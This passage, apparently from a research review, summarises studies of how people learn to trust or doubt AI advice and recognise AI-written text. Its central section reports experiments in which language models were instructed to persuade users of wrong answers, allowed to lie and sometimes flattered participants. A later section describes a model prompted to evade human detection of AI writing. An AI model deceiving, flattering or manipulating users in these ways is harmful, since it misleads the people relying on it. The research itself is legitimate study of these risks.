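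The first experiment gave participants no special help in judging the AI. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most people thought the scores were about right. This affected their decisions. The overconfident AI's advice improved their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated AI's advice.

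A bias of this size is hard to notice even with feedback. By a similar power calculation, detecting a gap of 10 points between an AI's average score and its accuracy takes around 160 answers. The bias in the experiment by Li and Steyvers was nearly twice as large, and participants only had to find the score above which answers were usually right, rather than estimate the bias.

In the second experiment, 126 new participants got feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's overall performance. The researchers also told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three quarters then described the AI's confidence correctly, but since they had been told, this is not evidence that they learned it from the feedback.

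Knowing that the AI was overconfident did not significantly improve participants' final accuracy. They followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice. They trusted its answers less, although it was right as often as before. Many seem to have concluded that the AI was bad at the task, when the useful lesson was to subtract about 10 points from its confidence scores.

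This weakens a suggestion by Li and Steyvers, who write that developers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration if users can correct for it themselves. Their participants could correct for it when they had an almost perfect score and nothing else to consider. When the bias was smaller and people had their own judgment to weigh against the score, they did better if the developer had calibrated it.

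### Human advisers

People do not seem to be naturally good at correcting other people's confidence either. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 participants watched two advisers, supposedly other people, say which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien and how sure they were. The participants saw the right answer after each of 120 trials. Every 30 trials, they also saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence.

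Participants then bet on 60 further trials in which the advisers disagreed, using only the advice because they couldn't see the pictures. In the main comparisons, both advisers were equally accurate, but one was overconfident or underconfident by a constant amount. The correct adjustment was about 15 points. Participants facing an underconfident adviser moved about 4 points in the wrong direction, and those facing an overconfident one made no adjustment on average. When one adviser was more accurate and both were equally confident, participants adjusted by about 13 points out of 15, so they had learned which adviser to believe more often but not how to correct for an adviser's overconfidence or underconfidence.

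Participants in this experiment only watched during the learning phase, had to follow two advisers at once and got no feedback on their bets. Any of these differences could explain why they did worse than the participants in Li and Steyvers's study, so the results don't show that people read an AI's confidence better than a person's.

Stanciu and Fiser also describe earlier research in which feedback changed opinions more than behaviour. In an experiment by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, people rated advisers as less credible when their confidence did not match their accuracy, but this did not affect how closely they followed each piece of advice. The advisers were either always right or always wrong, so participants had little reason to track the advisers' confidence from one trial to the next.

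### When the score changes its meaning

The simulated AI in the dot experiment behaved the same way in all 50 trials. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a score is misleading for a while and then becomes reliable again. Participants saw 60 made-up questions with an AI's answer and confidence score, said whether each answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They learned the outcome each time.

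One group saw informative scores from the AI throughout. A second group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary answers. The five errors had a lasting effect. The second group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. After the errors, the second group earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the first group earned 5.2. Five right answers with very low scores damaged people's trust less.

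The researchers varied the number of confident errors from one to nine in further groups. Participants who saw nine judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after it. Their bets hardly recovered, rising from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who had seen no confident errors bet 6.8 cents. They seem to have relearned how to read the score faster than they regained the confidence to act on it. Their caution cost them money in this experiment, but it may have been reasonable, since nobody had told them the AI was back to normal.

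Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question. They also fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other kind, even though the scores there were as informative as before. A user could also make the opposite mistake and keep trusting a familiar score after an update had made it less informative.

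None of these experiments tested whether someone who has learned to read one AI's score can apply the skill to another. Zonca's experiment came closest, because its participants met seven advisers in turn. Their use of advice settled within about the first 18 trials with each new adviser, though at a level well short of the best possible.

### Late feedback and no feedback

All the learning described so far depended on people finding out the truth within seconds. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied decisions whose consequences took longer to appear. In a naval battle game, 26 people divided five aircraft between attack and defence once a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI advised on attack and another on defence. The final score depended on the whole series of decisions.

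After a bad result, players often misjudged which decision had caused it. They tended to blame one of the two advisers and changed their strategy in ways that had little to do with the real problem. The study had no comparison group that got immediate feedback on each decision, so it can't show how much of this was due to the delay. But the tenant would face a similar difficulty if she lost a dispute over her deposit months after asking the chatbot several questions. She might have lost because of the deadline the chatbot gave her, a poorly worded letter or the landlord's better evidence.

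Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* tested this by letting people choose between an adviser who was usually right and one who usually agreed with them. On a task about the dates of events, they chose the agreeing adviser 51% of the time without feedback and 17% of the time with it. Experience alone may not help much. When Jones and colleagues had participants take advice from a real language model without telling them who had been right, participants' reliance on the model did not change during the experiment.

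## Advice from a persuasive model, with and without feedback

Chatbots give reasons for their answers but seldom show a confidence score, and a user who doubts the reasons can ask for more. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable this kind of advice is. They used a language model that sometimes argued for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

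Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not say that it had instructions to argue for a particular answer.

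The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

### The effect of a track record

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. The final question was always one the participant had been very unsure about.

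| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched on the final question, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, participants followed the unhelpful adviser much less often, though most still switched to its answer.

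Some participants would have switched anyway, because their original answers were close to guesses. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of such switches as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the original answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Average confidence was 0.21, so about 40% would have switched by chance. The 61% is clearly higher, so participants still gave some weight to an adviser they had just seen fail four times.

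Participants relied on the adviser more when they were unsure. The first four conversations covered questions they had felt confident about, and over these conversations they became steadily less willing to follow the unhelpful adviser. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

Participants could learn from the track record how reliable the adviser had been overall, but not whether its latest answer was right. On the final question, all three advisers were right about half the time, whatever their record. Participants could not have known this. When the helpful adviser's final answer was false, those who had met that adviser switched to its answer 96% of the time. Across all three groups, 51% of participants answered the final question correctly before the conversation and 47% did afterwards.

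### Trying to change a confident belief

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the two groups of students may have differed in more than feedback. Participants may also have been easy to persuade because they were unsure about the final question. Experiment 3 addressed both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a helpful or unhelpful adviser. Each participant's final question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. By chance alone, fewer than 3% of participants would have switched.

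Half the participants saw a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. The hint named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason.

| | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

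Feedback again improved participants' judgment, and those who received it distinguished sharply between the helpful and unhelpful advisers. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded slightly more people than the helpful one, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, when the helpful adviser made its first mistake, two thirds of the participants who had received feedback on its advice gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned to trust the adviser with good reason, and that trust made them more likely to accept the mistake.

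Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and that feedback mainly reduces it. The first two experiments fit this description, but in Experiment 3, feedback seems to have both raised and lowered trust. It raised the helpful adviser's success from 38% to 67% and lowered the unhelpful adviser's from 48% to 21%. With about 50 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain either change. Trust may have seemed unable to grow in Experiment 2 only because 90% of participants already followed the helpful adviser without feedback.

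### What the hints suggest about how people learn

A good record could make an adviser more persuasive in two ways. Participants might come to trust it much as they would a person, through rapport and a series of good explanations. Or they might learn that its answers are usually right, as people learned to use the confidence score in the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers. A hint offers no rapport or explanation, so if a good record makes hints more persuasive by as much as it does conversations, learning that the answers are usually right is probably enough to explain the effect.

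The results mostly fit the simpler account. When people received feedback, their odds of switching (the number who switched divided by the number who did not) were about eight times as high after a helpful record as after an unhelpful one in conversations, and about five times as high with hints. The difference was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that conversation and a good record add to persuasion separately. In their view, people learn whether the adviser's answer is a good or bad cue, and they find a conversation more convincing than a hint whatever the record.

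This is weak evidence against a role for rapport. Only about three people switched in the group that got feedback on unhelpful hints, so the ratio for hints is very uncertain. The researchers also measured how far participants' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer. A helpful record increased this movement by 37 percentage points in conversations and by 18 with hints, and the gap between those increases was just significant (p = 0.049).

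### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared a model with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online and assigned some of them to play the adviser, with the same instructions to argue for a given answer whether or not they believed it. The model was GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Every adviser was either helpful or mixed, and everyone receiving advice got feedback. The final question was one the participant had answered confidently, either rightly or wrongly.

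| Adviser | Switched after a helpful record | Switched after a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A good record made the model much more persuasive but had little effect for human advisers. This does not fit easily with the simpler account, because the human adviser's answers were just as good a cue. Participants may expect machines to be more consistent than people, and so treat a machine's past performance as a better guide to its next answer. The human advisers may also have weakened the effect of their good records by explaining right answers badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the models. For example, one wrote that the helium in the balloon "makes it defy gravity".

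Participants' ratings fit the second explanation. They thought helpful people and helpful models had been wrong about equally often, but they rated only the models as more reliable after a helpful record than after a mixed one (5.4 versus 4.3 out of 7).

People who got feedback learned at least as much from an AI's record as from a person's, which is mildly encouraging for Maynard's question. But they also trusted the AI more to begin with. In the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

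The researchers did not tell participants whether the adviser was a person or a model, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed it was an AI. Their high initial trust therefore does not seem to have come from mistaking it for a person.

### True claims persuade more, if people already know something

Jones and colleagues also found evidence that people can reject some false claims without feedback. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Under the bell-curve assumptions from the first section, this gives an AUROC of about 0.74, higher than readers achieved with the default explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the questions and procedures were very different.

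This advantage for true claims depended on how confident participants had been in their original answers. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements between participants and models from all four experiments, using only cases in which the adviser's record was unrelated to whether it was now right. The models persuaded 81% of participants when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

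Confidence mainly protected people who were right, so stubbornness cannot explain this pattern. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that a model would talk people out of their answer fell from 82% to 60% if they were right, but only from 83% to 77% if they were wrong. People who were confident and correct probably knew something they could check the model's argument against, like Kubsch's student who knows that energy is conserved.

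When participants in Experiment 3 saw only hints without feedback, they switched to right answers 25% of the time and to wrong answers 32% of the time. They seem to have needed an argument to compare the answer with, perhaps because a false answer may look plausible until someone tries to defend it.

Participants were slightly better at telling true advice from false when the adviser was human, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final question of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. These figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.72 for human advisers and 0.62 for GPT-5. Human advisers did worst, persuading 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had earlier rejected. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to make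 a good case for something they believe is false.

### Signs of a false argument

The models argued somewhat differently for true and false answers, so participants could in principle have learned to notice this. The models used calculations and appealed to scientific principles more often when arguing for true answers. For false answers, they more often began by acknowledging the participant's view, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but".

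A concession was a much clearer sign that the model's answer was false. Models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. Nearly half of all concessions came from one puzzle, which asks when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 often could not keep arguing for day 5.

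This sign disappeared with GPT-5, which did not concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the questions that produced the most concessions, but even on the questions they kept, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood. A user who had found it useful to press GPT-4.5 until it conceded would therefore have been misled by doing the same with GPT-5. An ordinary chatbot might also concede to a user who is wrong, since it has no instruction to defend its position.

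When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 complimented a participant's reasoning in its first message, the odds that the participant would switch were about two and a half times as high as when it did not, after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

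### Why rejecting false claims did not lower trust in the adviser

Without feedback, participants who rejected some of the unhelpful adviser's claims did not act as if they had concluded that it was unreliable. In Experiment 2, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0), but were just as likely to follow it on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was wrong.

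The design of the experiments may also have made learning without feedback unusually difficult. In earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues cite, people learned to prefer better advisers without seeing the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung found that participants did this by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if people are usually right when they feel sure. Jones and colleagues deliberately prevented this by choosing two questions that each participant had got right and two that they had got wrong. The helpful adviser agreed with the two right answers and the unhelpful adviser with the two wrong ones, so both agreed with the participant equally often.

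The questions were also tricky, and participants were wrong in 45% of the cases where they had been at least 90% confident. People's confident beliefs about everyday matters are probably right more often. A user who notices that a chatbot keeps contradicting things she knows well might therefore learn more about its reliability than these participants could, though she would also learn to trust a chatbot that shared her mistakes.

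Experiment 3 contains one possible sign of learning without feedback. The advantage for true claims grew over the first four conversations, mainly because participants became more willing to follow the helpful adviser. But each conversation had few disagreements to count, and the helpful adviser was no more persuasive than the unhelpful one on the final question.

### Recognising deception, and resisting it

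Feedback showed participants that an adviser was wrong but did not help them work out why. Every false argument came from the researchers' instructions. At the end of Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The average ratings for the unhelpful adviser were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, and the two ratings were also nearly identical for the other advisers.

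If a chatbot makes unintentional mistakes in physics, a user might reasonably still use it for history. But if somebody has instructed it to mislead her, its good answers on other topics shouldn't reassure her, because they may be intended to win her trust.

In the first three experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire about traits that may make people easier to persuade. The trait most clearly linked to switching was need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. This partly supports Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users are not especially safe.

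But people who are hard to persuade may reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice. The analysis adjusted for whether the adviser was right, but did not test whether people with a high need for cognition resisted false claims more than true ones.

### How the experiments differ from ordinary use

Participants had only five short conversations, all in one session. Three of the four experiments used students at a single American university, and nobody earned more for giving correct answers. The researchers measured persuasion immediately afterwards, so the effects may have faded later. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so the finding that people do not learn without it comes entirely from students.

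More importantly, the models were told to persuade. A chatbot in ordinary use usually gives wrong answers by accident and does not have to defend them when a user objects. Jones and colleagues note that comparable studies usually find changes in belief of 5 to 15 percentage points, while their own models moved confidence by up to 48 points. Their results therefore probably exaggerate how easily chatbots change people's minds, at least when people have views of their own.

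In another respect, the experiments made learning easier than it would be in practice. In the first four conversations, the helpful adviser was always right and the unhelpful one always wrong. Real chatbots differ much less. If one chatbot is right 90% of the time and another 80%, a user would need to check about 200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a power calculation like the one in the previous section.

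### How often users question an answer

Whether people could learn in practice depends on how often they find out that a chatbot was wrong. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) provide some evidence from about 98,000 real conversations, which contained 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. Nearly two thirds of the pairs came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. The rest came from people who had agreed to let researchers record their use of ChatGPT.

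About three quarters of the pairs contained a checkable claim or recommendation and a reply that engaged with it. A language model classified these replies as checking, challenging or accepting. If an assistant says applications close on Friday, for example, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, and one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging. A user who carries on is accepting, even without saying she agrees.

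Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs. A human coder reviewed 200 examples of each label and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

This rate doesn't measure how often users got feedback. A user who asks the same assistant for confirmation may get the same mistake again, as the lawyer in Magnus's example did. A challenge is better evidence that the user had noticed an error, but the user may have been wrong. The transcripts also leave out users who looked up the answer elsewhere without mentioning it or left after a single answer.

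Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant pairs, users checked or challenged answers more than 70% of the time. These conversations were more common when users asked for technical help (14%) or information (12%) than for help with writing (5%). One possible reason is that users often get feedback when they try technical advice, as when code fails to run.

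Noticing a possible error seems to have made users only slightly more likely to challenge the next answer. Users challenged 35% of answers that came immediately after one they had challenged, compared with 10% of those that came after one they had accepted. But when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about three quarters of this difference remained. Most of it therefore arose because some conversations contained many challenges throughout.

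The wording of an answer had little relation to whether users questioned it. The ratio of checks to acceptances was only about 10% higher after answers that contained a hedge, after adjusting for topic, model and answer length. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, "not sure" clearly lowered readers' confidence. Users may pay less attention to hedges when nobody is asking them to rate an answer, but the hedges here were also more varied, and a simple search for words and phrases will have misidentified some.

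Users often had nothing to check. In about 32% of the relevant pairs, the answer mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The search for references to authority produced many false matches, and allowing for these reduces the ratio between the two figures from 24 to 1 to between 10 and 20 to 1. Users may have seen a smaller gap still, because the saved transcripts omit some sources that the original product displayed.

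### How users say they check

People report checking answers much more often than these conversations suggest. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, using mostly open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

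These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how much people check. Some participants said they verified everything but also described relying on summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite two larger surveys with less favourable results. In one, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and in the other, only 27% of people in Germany said they regularly checked AI-generated content. Observed checking can be even rarer. In a browsing study that Jaidka and Cai describe, people hardly ever opened the sources cited in AI search summaries.

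About two thirds of the participants said they had come across made-up or false answers, and another 14% were not sure. Of those who had, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistencies or plain mistakes, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Several said they had become more careful with experience. One used to expect nearly every answer to be right, and another now questioned answers much more. But about half of the participants said learning about these errors had not changed their trust, and some lost trust only after seeing an example in the survey.

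Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to spot false answers when checking isn't feasible, though they warn that it can produce unjustified confidence. Their evidence is that people say they use intuition this way, but they did not test whether anyone could tell right answers from wrong ones.

A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer by considering how badly a mistake would affect them. This is sensible, and it would also give them feedback on some answers that look good. Others said they checked when an answer seemed strange or unclear. That saves effort, but it gives them feedback on an unrepresentative selection of answers.

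Suppose a user gets 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Ten of the wrong answers look odd to her, and so do five of the right ones. She checks these 15 and finds that ten are wrong, so she learns, correctly, that odd-looking answers are usually mistaken. But ten of the other 85 answers are also wrong, and she never finds out. She will conclude from her experience that her intuition works well, although it missed half the errors. Without feedback on the errors she missed, she also can't learn other cues that might have exposed them. To find them, she would have to check some answers that look fine, such as a deadline of a reasonable length.

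## Recognising AI-written text

Some people have become very good, without training, at telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The tenant doesn't need this skill, because she already knows a chatbot wrote the answers she gets. But the skill shows that people can learn regularities in what models write, and it gives some idea of why accuracy is harder to learn.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a model wrote another article from the same title and subtitle. The readers did not see the titles and never found out which of their judgments were right.

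GPT-4o wrote half of the first 60 articles. Four readers who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but attributed about 52% of the human articles to AI. Five readers who often used models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and attributed only 3% of the human ones to AI. Under the bell-curve assumptions from the first section, these results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.99. The two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5.

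The five frequent users then judged four more batches of 60 articles. In one, GPT-4o had paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. In another, the researchers had tried to "humanise" the articles (make them seem more human) by giving OpenAI's o1-pro a guide to the clues the five readers used and telling it to avoid those clues.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles identified by majority vote | By individual readers | Human articles misjudged by individual readers |
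|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–97% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23% |

By majority vote, the five readers misjudged one of the 300 articles, labelling an o1-pro article as human-written. Someone reading alone has no majority to rely on, though, and one of the five did very badly on the o1-pro articles.

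These results don't mean that most frequent users have the skill. The researchers found one of the five in a pilot study, then tested ten more people who often used language models and had a professional background in writing or editing, and only four passed. This selection probably inflates the scores on the first batch of articles, which were used for the test, but it can't explain the results on the 240 new ones.

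### Which clues helped and which misled

The readers explained every judgment, and 53% of the frequent users' explanations mentioned vocabulary. They had noticed that models overuse words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". Sentence structure, including lists of exactly three things, came up in 36% of explanations. Other clues were vaguely optimistic conclusions, quotations in which every expert sounded alike, and verbs such as "notes" where a journalist would repeat "says". Only one reader noticed the recurring names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah.

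When the readers correctly identified a paraphrased article as AI-written, they mentioned typical AI words 88% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's original articles. This may be because GPT-4o also did the paraphrasing and added more of these words.

The less experienced readers often misunderstood the same features. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words to look for. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than models. The human articles contained more grammatical errors, and the frequent users knew this. Like the neonatal nurses, the frequent users had learned that a familiar sign can mean the opposite in a new setting. None of the experiments on how readers judge AI answers found such a clear case of people learning to read AI differently.

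Some clues also misled the frequent users. One reader took contractions, slang and words such as "actually" as signs of a human writer. o1-pro used an informal style more often, and this reader identified only 17% of its ordinary articles and none of its humanised ones. Another relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but had never used Claude, which overuses different words. This reader missed 20% of Claude's articles and wrongly attributed 30% of the human articles in that batch to AI. Human writers also use words such as "delve" and "crucial", and readers cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for the human articles they misjudged.

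### Training readers with feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether people can learn from feedback to tell AI-written text from human writing. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts from various genres, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants who were told immediately after each pair whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback during the task.

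The feedback must have improved participants' ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, because each pair contained one of each and becoming more suspicious of everything would not have helped. The percentages are equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.65 with feedback and 0.55 without. If participants had seen one text at a time, the same ability would have given them about 61% correct judgments with feedback and 54% without. This is a real improvement, but participants who received feedback were still far less accurate than the frequent users in the American study.

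Feedback also taught people more about their own limits. Without it, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident. Feedback largely corrected this, along with mistaken beliefs about how rigid and readable AI writing is. A teacher who has learned that she often can't recognise AI writing is less likely to act on a hunch and accuse a student of cheating.

Earlier training worked less well. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which training raised readers' accuracy on text from GPT-3, an older model, to only about 55%. Professional experience of a subject does not seem to be enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly classified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, similar to that of the Czech readers who received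 feedback, though the two groups judged different texts.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated either the American or the Czech experiment with 2026 models. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude that people cannot recognise AI-written news, but the newest of their six models was GPT-4o. Models also wrote about 98% of the news fragments, leaving very few human ones for comparison. They report that readers improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and got worse after about 30, apparently from fatigue, but readers could have improved just by answering "machine" more often. They also report that each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but they give the total as 2,318.

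### How people learn without a teacher

The frequent users in the American study got no feedback from the researchers, but they had probably had plenty of it at work. People who ask a model for a draft and then edit it know that the model wrote it, so each draft gives them a correctly labelled example of AI text. They also have examples they know to be human, including their own writing and the many texts they have read from before chatbots existed.

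A person would need about 1,000 labelled examples, half AI-written and half human-written, to notice a clue with an AUROC of only 0.55, according to the power calculation in the section on confidence scores. An editor who worked on 20 AI texts and 20 human ones a week would reach that number in about six months. She might need fewer texts, because a model may use the same phrase several times in a long article.

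Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that the chatbot wrote the answer, but seldom finds out whether it was right. A tenant could read a thousand answers about housing law and learn to recognise the chatbot's style without learning anything about its mistakes.

This explanation is plausible, but Russell and colleagues did not test it. The five may already have been unusually observant readers. Milička and colleagues found that how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy, so use alone does not seem to teach the skill. The kind of use may matter more. One of the four unsuccessful American readers used language models every day, but worked in finance and operations and did not use them for writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts may pay little attention to its style, while an editor has to examine each sentence. Writing experience doesn't seem to be enough either, since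 some of the other unsuccessful readers were writers who had seldom or never used AI.

### Clues that wear out

Some of the best-known clues have already become less useful. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, found that "delve" and similar words became much more common up to 2024 and then declined. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the excess of such words in AI-assisted prose fell from 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026. AI use rose over the same period, so a reader who looked only for these words could have thought it was falling.

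Writers may be removing words that they know readers associate with AI. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) describes research by Geng and Trotta, who found that words such as "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people publicised them as signs of AI, while other words typical of AI kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think authors changed how they used AI tools. If so, a word can stop being a useful sign of AI because too many people have learned to look for it.

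The models have changed too. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tested five models and found that their characteristic words depended more on the year of the model than on the company that made it. Five models are too few to establish this, but the result fits the rise and fall in the use of "delve".

Other clues have lasted longer. In the astronomy papers, "underscore" and "notably" kept becoming more common after "delve" declined. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked recent language models to judge who had written more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and misjudged only one of 9,687 human texts. To explain their decisions, the models mostly cited traits of AI writing that earlier researchers had described. AI text therefore still contains clues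 that models this capable can detect, but it is less clear whether people can still notice them.

Automatic detectors show how quickly the ability to recognise AI-written text can become outdated and how it might recover. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical writing by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out while the researchers were preparing the paper. One of their detectors, set to almost never flag human writing as AI-written, caught only 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. After the researchers added 1,150 passages from the two new models to its training data, an increase of about 1.5%, it caught 65%. People who write with the latest models regularly see new text that they know is AI-written, so they may be able to update the clues they look for in a similar way. Someone who learned a list of typical AI words in 2024 would have to find out that it was out of date.

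### Why recognising AI text is not the same as judging it

A clue can be excellent evidence that AI wrote a text without helping readers judge whether the text is accurate. Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 30% of a chatbot's answers and 5% of human answers, but is equally common in the chatbot's right and wrong answers. A reader who sees the word has good reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote the answer. If she already knows that, the word doesn't help her judge whether the answer is right.

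Recognising AI text can still help people decide how much to trust an article with no named author. If AI articles on some topic are less accurate than human ones, a reader who can tell them apart can trust the AI articles less. But she would discount all of them equally, including the accurate ones.

Quotations are a partial exception, because a reader who recognises a fake quote has found both a sign of AI and a false statement. Russell and colleagues told the models to include quotes from relevant experts but gave them no interviews to quote from, so many of the quotes were presumably invented. However, the researchers did not study factual accuracy, and it did not seem to be an important clue for their readers.

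*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to recognise AI authorship and the tendency to doubt bad content did not go together. The researchers asked 99 Polish students how far they accepted that their views about health might be wrong, a trait called intellectual humility. Each student then read one of three conversations about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was scientifically accurate, one made unsupported claims (for example, that exercise "detoxifies the brain"), and one described fictional processes.

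The students rated the accurate conversation the most credible, with an average of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 3.7 and 3.4 for the others. The test statistics in the paper give an AUROC for content of 0.83, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reader of the accurate conversation rated it higher than a reader of the fictional one rated theirs, counting ties as half. This figure comes from a single example of each kind.

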